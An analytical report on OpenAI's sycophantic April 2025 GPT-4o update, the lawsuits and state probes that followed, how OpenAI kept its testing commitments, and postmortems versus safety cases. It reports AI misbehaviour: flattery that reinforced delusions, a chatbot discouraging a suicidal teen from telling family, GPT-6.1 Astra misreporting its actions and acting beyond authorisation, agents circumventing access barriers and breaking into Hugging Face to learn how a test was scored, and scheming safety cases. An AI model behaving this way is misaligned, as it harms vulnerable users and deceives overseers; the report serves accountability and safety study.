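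GPT-4o suggested outside help about as often as GPT-5, but at different times. GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. GPT-4o's pattern is more dangerous for someone who becomes more deluded over a long conversation. However, GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply.

The study is small, with 56 conversations, and a simulated user may not behave like a person in distress. Its API tests took place in October 2025, so they did not use the April update and may not have used the exact version that OpenAI restored. They do show that GPT-4o was still reinforcing delusions more than five months after the rollback. GPT-4o's API results had hardly changed since August, and the reversal the team found over those two months was in GPT-5.

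Nobody outside OpenAI can now compare the April update with the March version on the same conversations, which is the comparison that matters most. OpenAI could if it has kept both models.

### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August, and their case is the best known of the lawsuits over GPT-4o. OpenAI began rolling out the April update 13 days after his death, so the update could not have contributed to it.

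Raine's case bears on earlier versions of GPT-4o, perhaps the March version in particular. OpenAI released that version on 27 March, and he probably used it during his last two weeks. But his conversations about suicide had started earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries date them to March, while Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* for the family places the first ones in late 2024.

The complaint blames sycophancy as one part of a design that it traces to the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. Other parts include memory, humanlike mannerisms and a tendency to keep conversations going. The family's lawyers also allege that OpenAI weakened its rules twice. In May 2024, they write, it replaced an instruction to refuse requests for self-harm content with one to stay in conversations about mental health and encourage users to seek support. In February 2025 it removed self-harm from its list of disallowed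 content, although the Model Spec still barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

The alleged internal warnings also concern the 2024 launch. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week so that it could launch a day before a Google event, and Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming. Much of this account comes from press reports, and no court has tested it yet. If it is true, OpenAI had overridden its own staff's doubts about GPT-4o at least once before April 2025. That would make the later decision look less like an isolated lapse, but we still would not know what the April testers said.

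Another allegation, that OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions, closely resembles the testing failure in April. Lawyers at Edelson PC infer this from results that OpenAI published with GPT-5, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on a test about self-harm instructions when testers asked single questions, but 73.5% in longer conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

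In a November 2025 court filing, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI argued that Raine's full chat history shows his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It wrote that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. TechSpot reported that the company also blamed his "misuse" of the product, because its terms of service prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the family's original complaint had quoted selectively from his chats.

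Eli Wade-Scott, a lawyer for the family, told PolitiFact that it was disingenuous for OpenAI to shift liability, since ChatGPT was the last thing Raine talked to before he died. Both sides may be describing the transcripts accurately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged Raine from telling his family what he intended. A hundred referrals to help would not make up for those replies, though his earlier history makes it harder to establish how much they contributed to his death.

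### What the later lawsuits would have to prove

Seven more lawsuits followed in California in November 2025, four of them over deaths. Lawyers for those plaintiffs asked the courts to handle their cases together with the Raines'. OpenAI supported the request, and the Raines opposed it. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued on 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request and added four newer cases, bringing the total to 12. He paused the cases until a judge was assigned to coordinate them.

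In their request, the lawyers wrote that the first eight cases all involve the same version of GPT-4o, and deaths and harms that arose "in or after April 2025". That description may be accurate enough for deciding whether one judge should handle the cases, but not for deciding what caused an injury, because in April alone ChatGPT users had the March version, then the April update, then the March version again.

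To connect an injury to the April update, a plaintiff would need conversations from the few days when it was live. Chat logs should make the dates easy to check. The plaintiff would also need some reason to think the March version would have replied differently. The best evidence would come from running the same conversations through both models many times, which would require OpenAI's cooperation or a court order.

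Most plaintiffs don't need to trace their harm to the April update. They argue that OpenAI designed GPT-4o badly and failed to warn people about it, and a dangerous reply from the March version would support that argument just as well as one from the April update. The April episode is more useful to them as evidence of what OpenAI knew. By 2 May 2025, the company had publicly acknowledged that a sycophantic model could reinforce negative emotions and encourage impulsive actions. Anyone harmed by GPT-4o's sycophancy after that date can argue that OpenAI had already identified the danger.

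Some staff also appear to have recognised related dangers much earlier. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested its technology around 2020 and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance when asked about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

The coordinated cases have moved slowly. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the lawyers who would lead them, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By then Microsoft was also a defendant. A separate federal case over a man who killed his mother and then himself is proceeding after Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to put it on hold, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over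 chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In October 2026 the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco.

### What the states want to know

According to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*, 42 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies in December 2025 to express "serious concerns" about sycophantic chatbots. They demanded stronger safeguards and more rigorous testing.

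A coalition of 42 attorneys general then opened an investigation of OpenAI and served a subpoena on 12 June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, led the effort, and that the subpoena covers sycophancy and how OpenAI engages and retains users. Records on both subjects could help settle whether OpenAI chose the April update because it brought people back to ChatGPT more often. A subpoena demands information and does not accuse the company of breaking the law. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Associated Press it would respond "constructively".

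Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety while its products were causing harm. The states also cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent.

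Because the main charge concerns what OpenAI told the public, the states may not have to trace each injury to a particular version of GPT-4o. Their manipulation claim is harder to support with the April update. The higher rate at which users returned may well have influenced the launch, but OpenAI could have rewarded flattery by mistake while trying to build something people like.

### What belongs to the April update

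The April update can fairly be blamed for the surge in flattery that users noticed that weekend and for the emotional effects that OpenAI admitted in its second post. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT each week, so some very likely acted on bad advice that the March version would not have given. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not tie any of the crises they found to those days, nor do the plaintiffs in the general description of their cases, though dated chat logs may later provide that link.

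If GPT-4o's sycophancy caused a large share of the crises reported in 2025, most of that harm probably came from the versions OpenAI kept in use for months. They were less extreme than the April update, but people spent far more time with them. Restoring the March version and keeping it may therefore have done more damage than launching the April update.

The April update may have prevented some later harm by making the model's sycophancy obvious. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already developing tests for sycophancy, and that it mainly concluded from the episode that it urgently needed to finish them. The March version had not led OpenAI to that conclusion in the previous four weeks, even though users were complaining about it too.

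## Has OpenAI kept the commitments it made in May 2025?

OpenAI's second post included six commitments about how it would test, approve and announce its models. Since then, the company has built much better tests, and in September 2026 it cancelled a model because of the model's behavior. But several of the commitments concern how staff weigh evidence inside the company, which outsiders can rarely check.

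| Commitment | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approve behaviour before each launch, and block launches over it | Partly kept | OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but launched an August 2026 update with a worse self-harm score |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases | Not verifiable | OpenAI did not say which launches would have one |
| Give hands-on testing more weight | Not verifiable | Testers' reports and their effect on decisions are internal |
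| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Kept | OpenAI measured sycophancy in both for GPT-5 |
| Test adherence to the Model Spec better | Partly kept | OpenAI publishes scores for some rules, but its August 2026 system card has no section on sycophancy |
| Announce all updates, with known limitations | Partly kept | Detailed reports in 2026, but only a short post on X for a personality change in August 2025 |

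### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's first and most important commitment was to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before every launch. It promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to act on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests looked good.

The clearest test of this promise came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal had first reported the news earlier that day. OpenAI had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October.

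Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in an interview with the Journal and a statement to the media. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what users had authorised and whether it reported its actions accurately. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the Journal's description of both faults: the model sometimes misled users about what it had or had not done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Together these faults make a model hard to supervise, because a user who gets a false report has no reason to look for the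 unauthorised action.

GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in another way, by becoming less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. Jain told the Journal there was a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. A model that learns to get past obstacles may also get past those that users put there on purpose. The April update had a similar problem, since changes that each looked like an improvement also made the model flatter users.

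Neither Pearl nor the newsletter Transformer's commentary on the decision gives scores for the cancelled model, GPT-6.1 Astra, so readers cannot tell how far it fell short. Its predecessor's results give some idea of the standard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on simulated office tasks designed to induce mistakes such as unauthorised purchases or leaks of private data. With its usual instructions about when to ask for confirmation, GPT-6 Astra caused such outcomes in 3.0% of cases, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore have behaved worse than its predecessor but still better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released that summer.

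OpenAI had also been willing to launch a model that got worse in one of these areas. It released GPT-5.6 even though it reported in the system card that the model had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks.

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches over deception. By the time it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it had introduced alignment tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it widely, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI probably changed its approach because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that July. The break-in may have done more than the sycophancy episode to make OpenAI act on its promise.

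### How it compares with withholding the April update

Cancelling Astra 6.1 had downsides for OpenAI. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that the news broke the day before the company's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Many users would presumably have liked a model that gave up less easily, but OpenAI withheld it because of its behaviour, as it had promised to do.

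But this was an easier decision than the one in April 2025. Jain had two evaluations that showed a decline, whereas the April testers had only an impression. People also disagree more about how warm a chatbot should be than about whether it should lie about finishing a task. And neither Pearl nor Jackson mentions an A/B test in which users preferred GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI may not have had to overrule any favourable results. The cancellation shows that a bad score for deception can stop a launch, but it reveals little about what OpenAI would do if a few testers disliked the personality of a model that users loved.

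Jackson thought OpenAI had made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. He argued that a company has strong financial reasons to release its best model, and that its competitors might be less careful. OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults, and Jackson pointed out that the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of how safely it does this.

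### The update that launched despite a worse score

Less than two months before, OpenAI had faced a decision more like the one in April 2025. On 6 August 2026 it replaced ChatGPT's GPT-5.5 Instant with two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that update, includes tests in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. The simulated user reacts to each reply, so a conversation can go wrong gradually. OpenAI measures the share of replies that comply with its policies, and the table shows the share that did not.

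| Version | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.6% | 1.3% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.4% | 3.5% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 1.9% | 1.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.9% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 1.9% | 3.9% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 2.3% | 3.5% | 8.9% |

OpenAI built these tests around cases its models handled badly, so the rates don't show how often such replies occur in everyday use. The rates are more useful for comparing versions. On self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the policy three times as often as the version it replaced. OpenAI called this a statistically significant regression but launched the update because it had seen no increase in bad replies during online experiments. It planned to keep monitoring after the launch and to investigate why the tests and the online experiments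 gave different results.

This was a better argument for launching than the one OpenAI had in April 2025. The online experiments measured harmful replies, whereas the earlier A/B test had measured signs of approval. The experiments could also have been large enough to detect a real increase in harmful replies, but OpenAI did not give their size alongside the result. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that 0.5% of the old model's replies about self-harm were bad, that 1.5% of the new model's were, and that one message in a thousand concerned self-harm. OpenAI would need about 1,800 self-harm replies from each model to detect that difference at three standard errors. That would take 1.8 million messages per model, which ChatGPT can easily supply.

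The update also had large benefits. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult prompts, and its score on a set of health questions for clinicians rose from 38.4 to 54.0. Its self-harm result was still better than that of any version before June.

Even so, OpenAI launched the model before it had explained why its tests gave conflicting results. A worse score in a simulation is the kind of "proxy measurement" that OpenAI had promised to block launches over, even when online results looked good. A short delay to read the failed conversations and look for similar ones in real use would have fit that promise better. The launch is the main reason for calling the commitment only partly kept. It doesn't clearly break the commitment, because OpenAI never promised to block every update with a worse score.

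On emotional reliance, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was about three and a half times that of the June update, yet OpenAI named self-harm as the only significant regression. A gap that large would normally be statistically significant with about 240 or more independent replies per model. The test may therefore have been small, or the replies within each conversation may have been too similar to count separately. In either case, the test would be a weak basis for approving a model's behaviour, because it could not distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 4%.

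### Alpha tests and testers' opinions

OpenAI said it planned to introduce an alpha phase "in some cases", for users who wanted to give direct feedback before a launch. It did not specify which cases, so a launch without an alpha phase would not by itself break the commitment.

An alpha phase could have helped in April, because alpha testers know the model is new and can report that it has started praising everything. But people who volunteer to try new models are probably more experienced with chatbots than the average user, so they could miss how the model affects someone lonely or unwell.

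OpenAI's promise to give hands-on testing more weight "before making a model available to any of our users" is just as hard to check. Taken literally, "any of our users" would include those in an A/B test, so the experts would have to give their opinion before that test began. To verify that OpenAI works this way, outsiders would need to know how many testers objected to each model, when they objected and what happened next. OpenAI could publish this information without naming anyone.

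OpenAI does publish the findings of some outside testers and, to its credit, included findings from two of them in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, had three days to test a nearly final version of the model. It recorded few cases of deception, but warned that this was not substantial evidence about how the model would behave, partly because it had so little time and partly because the model often recognised that it was being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that in simulated hacking exercises, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. These findings come from structured tests, so they do not show how much weight OpenAI gives to an experienced tester who says a model feels wrong.

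### Measuring sycophancy and emotional reliance

OpenAI kept its promise to improve its tests. The *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, included sycophancy test results of the kind the company had lacked in April. OpenAI ran its models on a fixed set of messages resembling real ChatGPT conversations and scored the replies for sycophancy, where lower is better. The latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the slower reasoning version scored 0.040. OpenAI also graded a random sample of replies from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

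OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5, so the results could overstate the improvement if the model learned to avoid only the flattery that a grader detects. But much of the improvement was probably real, since GPT-5 also behaved much better than GPT-4o in the ChatGPT conversations that Kirgis and colleagues simulated.

In October 2025, OpenAI introduced tests for mental health and emotional reliance, and used them to compare the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with an update launched on 3 October. The company reported in a blog post that compliance rose from 50% to 97% in difficult conversations about emotional reliance, and from 27% to 92% in those about mental health. The improvements are large, but they also show that OpenAI was still launching models without tests for some foreseeable harms. The August version became the default three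 months after OpenAI described emotional over-reliance as a safety concern, and remained so for seven weeks.

Outside experts found both progress and gaps. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental-health problems and gave more specific advice, but it did not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that GPT-5 handled simulated crises much better than before, but still faltered when users felt addicted to chatbots. OpenAI's newer simulated conversations address the problem of conversation length by counting violations in every reply. OpenAI says that by this measure, GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

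OpenAI has also become better at comparing new models with old ones before launch. For GPT-6 Astra, it took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had both the new model and the older GPT-5.6 Sol continue each conversation from the last turn. A monitoring system flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The same method would work well for measuring sycophancy if OpenAI used real ChatGPT conversations and counted unearned praise.

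OpenAI already uses real conversations to estimate how common some other faults will be. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, so about one in 2,100 would not. Users would learn much more from a similar figure for sycophancy than from a score of 0.052.

OpenAI has not reported sycophancy consistently. The table of contents of its August 2026 system card lists mental health, jailbreaks, hallucinations and several other subjects, but no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may well have tested for it, but readers cannot follow the results from GPT-5 to the update the card covers. OpenAI also warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because it keeps changing its prompts and graders.

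Critics also dispute whether the tests were good enough. Kirgis and colleagues cite legal filings that describe the testing reported for GPT-5 as woefully inadequate for behaviour that could lead to users' deaths. That criticism could be fair even if OpenAI had greatly improved its tests since April 2025.

### Testing the Model Spec's rules

OpenAI also promised to improve its tests of whether its models follow the Model Spec. Its tests for teenage users show what this can look like. OpenAI turned the Model Spec's principles for users under 18 into more detailed policies, and in August 2026 it began publishing scores for how often its models comply with them in each of six subjects. In difficult conversations about eating disorders, GPT-5.6 Sol complied 81% of the time, compared with 64% for the version it replaced. On emotional reliance, it scored 92%, down from 94%.

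OpenAI has also tested whether models respect restrictions in situations that were not in their training. In one set of workplace tasks, the model ran into a barrier such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. OpenAI wrote this test after it finished training GPT-6 Astra, so the model could not have been trained on it. This makes the result more convincing than a good score from a grader also used in training.

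OpenAI was right to prioritise these tests, because they cover serious risks. But while the August 2026 card reports how well the new model followed the rules on eating disorders and violence, it has no section on the rule that the April 2025 update broke. OpenAI has therefore only partly kept this commitment.

### Announcing what has changed

In its second post, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and to explain their known limitations. On 15 August 2025, after complaints that GPT-5 was too formal, it made the model "warmer and friendlier". It announced the change on X, describing it as subtle and saying that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. This was better than the April announcement because it told users that the personality had changed and that OpenAI had tested for the most obvious risk. But the post gave no test scores or limitations. Users learned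 in October that this version had complied with the company's policies in only about half of the difficult conversations about emotional reliance.

OpenAI's reports on smaller updates have since become much more detailed. In its August 2026 card, OpenAI disclosed the worse self-harm result and its reason for launching anyway. Its *Deployment safety* web page, which lists its safety reports, includes separate entries for updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in October 2026. OpenAI also corrected its GPT-6 Astra report in September, revising the health scores after discovering that it had set up the tests wrongly and adding a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not prove that the model was reliable.

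In May 2025 OpenAI also opened its *Evaluations hub*, a public page for reporting models' safety scores after launch as well as at launch. The page covers disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and whether models correctly prioritize conflicting instructions. A model could do well on all four and still be very sycophantic.

### The pressure to be liked

While OpenAI was making these changes, it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users wanted the old model back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some found GPT-5 colder and felt as if they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI gave paying users access to GPT-4o again. Altman conceded that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on in their work.

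OpenAI was now offering a model that it had measured as nearly three times as sycophantic as the replacement. There were reasonable arguments for this. Adults can prefer a warmer chatbot without being deluded, and losing a familiar one overnight may distress people who rely on it. The restored model was also not the April update. But the decision shows how hard it is to withdraw a model once people are attached to it, which is a strong reason to look for this kind of problem before launch.

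In October 2025 Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, according to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

The growth target gave staff another reason to favour a model that people wanted to come back to, because daily use is close to one of the measures on which the April update had done well. The target does not show that OpenAI lowered its standards. Staff could also attract users by making ChatGPT faster or more accurate, and in the same month OpenAI launched the update that did much better on emotional reliance. In mid-October, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental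 health issues", and the company let users choose personalities such as "friendly", "candid" and "quirky". This choice is a sensible response to different tastes, as long as OpenAI tests each personality for sycophancy.

In December Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported that he told staff to improve ChatGPT by making better use of signals from users, the kind of training data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. None of the six commitments prohibited this.

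OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite protests from users who were attached to it. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That could still be several hundred thousand people, but OpenAI risked losing little daily use by retiring the model.

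## Can an explanation written afterwards replace reasons recorded before release?

OpenAI wrote its second post knowing how the launch had turned out, and outsiders cannot check some of the promises in it. A dated document written before each launch would help with both problems. But a postmortem can serve purposes that no advance document can, and engineers in other industries have learned that advance documents can also fail badly.

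### What a postmortem does well

People writing a postmortem know which fault to look for. Before the launch, OpenAI had many test results and little reason to pick out the few facts that bore on flattery. Once users complained, its staff could work backwards from the flattery to the reward signals, the memory change and the missing test. OpenAI published this early diagnosis four days after it began the rollback. Another company considering training on its own users' votes now has a concrete reason to measure sycophancy first, and again after combining that change with others.

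How much a postmortem explains depends on who writes it and what they can see. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several organisations investigated. Hugging Face published a forensic analysis that counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face had no reason to protect OpenAI, but a victim mostly sees what an intruder did rather than why they did it.

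OpenAI wrote its own report and also invited outside investigators. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test was scored, often because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. Early reports had said the agents were trying to steal the answers. A company that believed those reports might only guard its answers better and keep giving its agents a reason to cheat.

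METR's independence had limits. OpenAI chose the period METR could examine and could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR wrote that it had flagged any redaction that mattered to its conclusions. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgement calls in drafting. The investigation did not cover how OpenAI had handled the incident. On the same terms, outside investigators could have explained why the April update flattered people without examining the decision to launch it.

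### How knowing the outcome changes judgement

Even an independent investigator knows how things turned out. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias.

In the first experiment in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975), students read a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, then estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff told other groups that the war had ended differently, and each group rated the ending it was given as more likely than the uninformed students did. Across 24 such comparisons covering four events, being told an outcome raised its estimated chance by an average of 10.8 percentage points.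 He then asked new groups to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, and the increase was still 9.2 points.

The students also rated the importance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. Students who did not know the ending gave 4.28 to the fact that British officers had become cautious only after some sharp defeats, and those who believed that the British had won gave it 5.78. The testers' unease about the April update may likewise seem more important in hindsight. It now looks like the most valuable information OpenAI had, but on 24 April it was a vague impression alongside many good results.

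People misremember their own predictions too. Fischhoff describes a study in which participants estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When asked later what they had predicted, they remembered giving events they believed had happened higher probabilities than they had. An OpenAI employee could therefore sincerely remember a stronger warning than anyone gave in April 2025.

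FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work on hindsight bias, with 890 participants, and two failures. The bias is a good reason to prefer dated documents to memories, but it doesn't justify correcting a witness's account by a fixed number of points.

Outcome bias is a different error, in which people judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly, even when they know exactly what the risks were. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct. In one case, a doctor performed an operation with an 8% death rate on a man with a heart condition. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man recovered and −0.05 when he died, although the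 risk was the same. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the same bias, even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

Baron and Hershey point out that when we do not know what a decision-maker knew, we can reasonably treat a bad outcome as some evidence that they overlooked or ignored something. Readers of OpenAI's post have not seen the test reports, so they can fairly count the failure somewhat against the company. With a dated record of what OpenAI knew, they would have less need to guess from the result.

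### Which launches get an explanation

A company that explains its own failure has an interest in how that failure is judged. Misreading test results in good faith is less embarrassing than deciding to put growth first, and the company can more easily promise to fix it.

Companies also rarely write postmortems about launches that went well, which makes it harder to learn from postmortems how seriously to take testers' doubts. Baron and Hershey make a similar point about commissions of inquiry, which governments seldom set up to examine successful policies.

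Consider again the 100 invented updates used earlier to compare rules for launching. Suppose OpenAI released all of them and wrote a postmortem for each of the 10 sycophantic ones. Six of those 10 postmortems would mention uneasy testers, and a reader might conclude that a company should always obey its testers. Records of all 100 launches would give a fuller picture:

| Testers' view | Sycophantic updates | Sound updates | Share that were sycophantic |
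|---|---|---|---|
| Uneasy | 6 | 18 | 25% |
| Not uneasy | 4 | 72 | 5% |

In this example, an update that prompts unease is almost five times as likely to be sycophantic, yet most warnings are still false alarms. A manager deciding how long to delay a launch needs to know both, but postmortems cover only the updates that turned out to be sycophantic.

The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to systematically log incidents of agents misbehaving and investigate the most serious ones in depth. That would reduce the problem, because less dramatic failures would also be recorded. But the log would still leave out launches where somebody had doubts and nothing went wrong.

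### Reasons written down in advance

When people write down their reasons before a launch, they cannot choose them to fit the result. The reasons may still be mistaken or evasive, but colleagues can challenge them while there is time to stop the release. If the writers also record who disagreed and why, later readers can find out what became of each objection.

The most developed document of this kind is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 and that engineers now also use them for aircraft, cars and tall buildings.

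*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to advanced AI and sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that its system cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, break a safety case into four parts:

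- **Scope:** the system, the setting and the conditions under which the argument holds.
- **Objectives:** what must be true for the system to be safe enough. In one sketch, the yearly chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million.
- **Arguments:** the claims that together imply that the system meets the objectives.
- **Evidence:** the test results, expert reports and other findings that support those claims.

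In the proposed process, the developer argues in writing that the system is safe, someone else reviews the argument, and the decision-makers then read it. They assume the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise. In April 2025, OpenAI treated launching as the default.

A reviewer looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the step from the evidence to the claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One premise was that a scheming model would need to match the most skilled humans at stealth. The model had done poorly on stealth tests, so the company concluded that it was safe in this respect.

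Google DeepMind's safety case relied on the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. The reviewers found a counterexample in the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, although nobody had been hiding anything. They could challenge the premise because Google DeepMind had written it down. However, they could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on the release or had produced it only as research.

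Barrett also worked on a study closer to the problem OpenAI faced. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that decision-makers write a statement of what they do and do not understand about a system. If they feel uneasy, they must look for the cause, such as an untested assumption or an awkward fact that someone has played down. If the unease remains after the search, it becomes a formal defeater; otherwise, they record it as resolved. The method is provisional, and the researchers have not tried its tests of understanding on real decision-makers.

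### A one-page record for the April update

A full safety case would have been excessive for an update to a chatbot's personality, but OpenAI could have written a much shorter document with the same parts. The record below relies only on what OpenAI's second post reports about the situation at launch. OpenAI has not disclosed who made the decision or whether it set any conditions for a rollback, so the entry for the decision-maker is blank and the rollback conditions are a suggestion.

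| Heading | Entry for 24 April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release the new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. |
| Main changes | Better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Training includes a new reward signal based on thumbs votes. |
| Claim | The new version serves users better than the current one and follows the Model Spec at least as well. |
| Evidence for | Offline evaluations look good, including those of behaviour. The small number of users in the A/B test seem to like the model. |
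| Assumption | A model that users like also serves them well. |
| Evidence against | Some expert testers feel that the model's behaviour is slightly off. Some are concerned about its tone and style. Nobody has explained why. |
| Not tested | Sycophancy. The Model Spec discourages it and staff have discussed the risk in GPT-4o, but no launch test measures it. |
| Reason to proceed | Test users' positive response outweighs the testers' impressions. |
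| Decided by | Name, role and date. |
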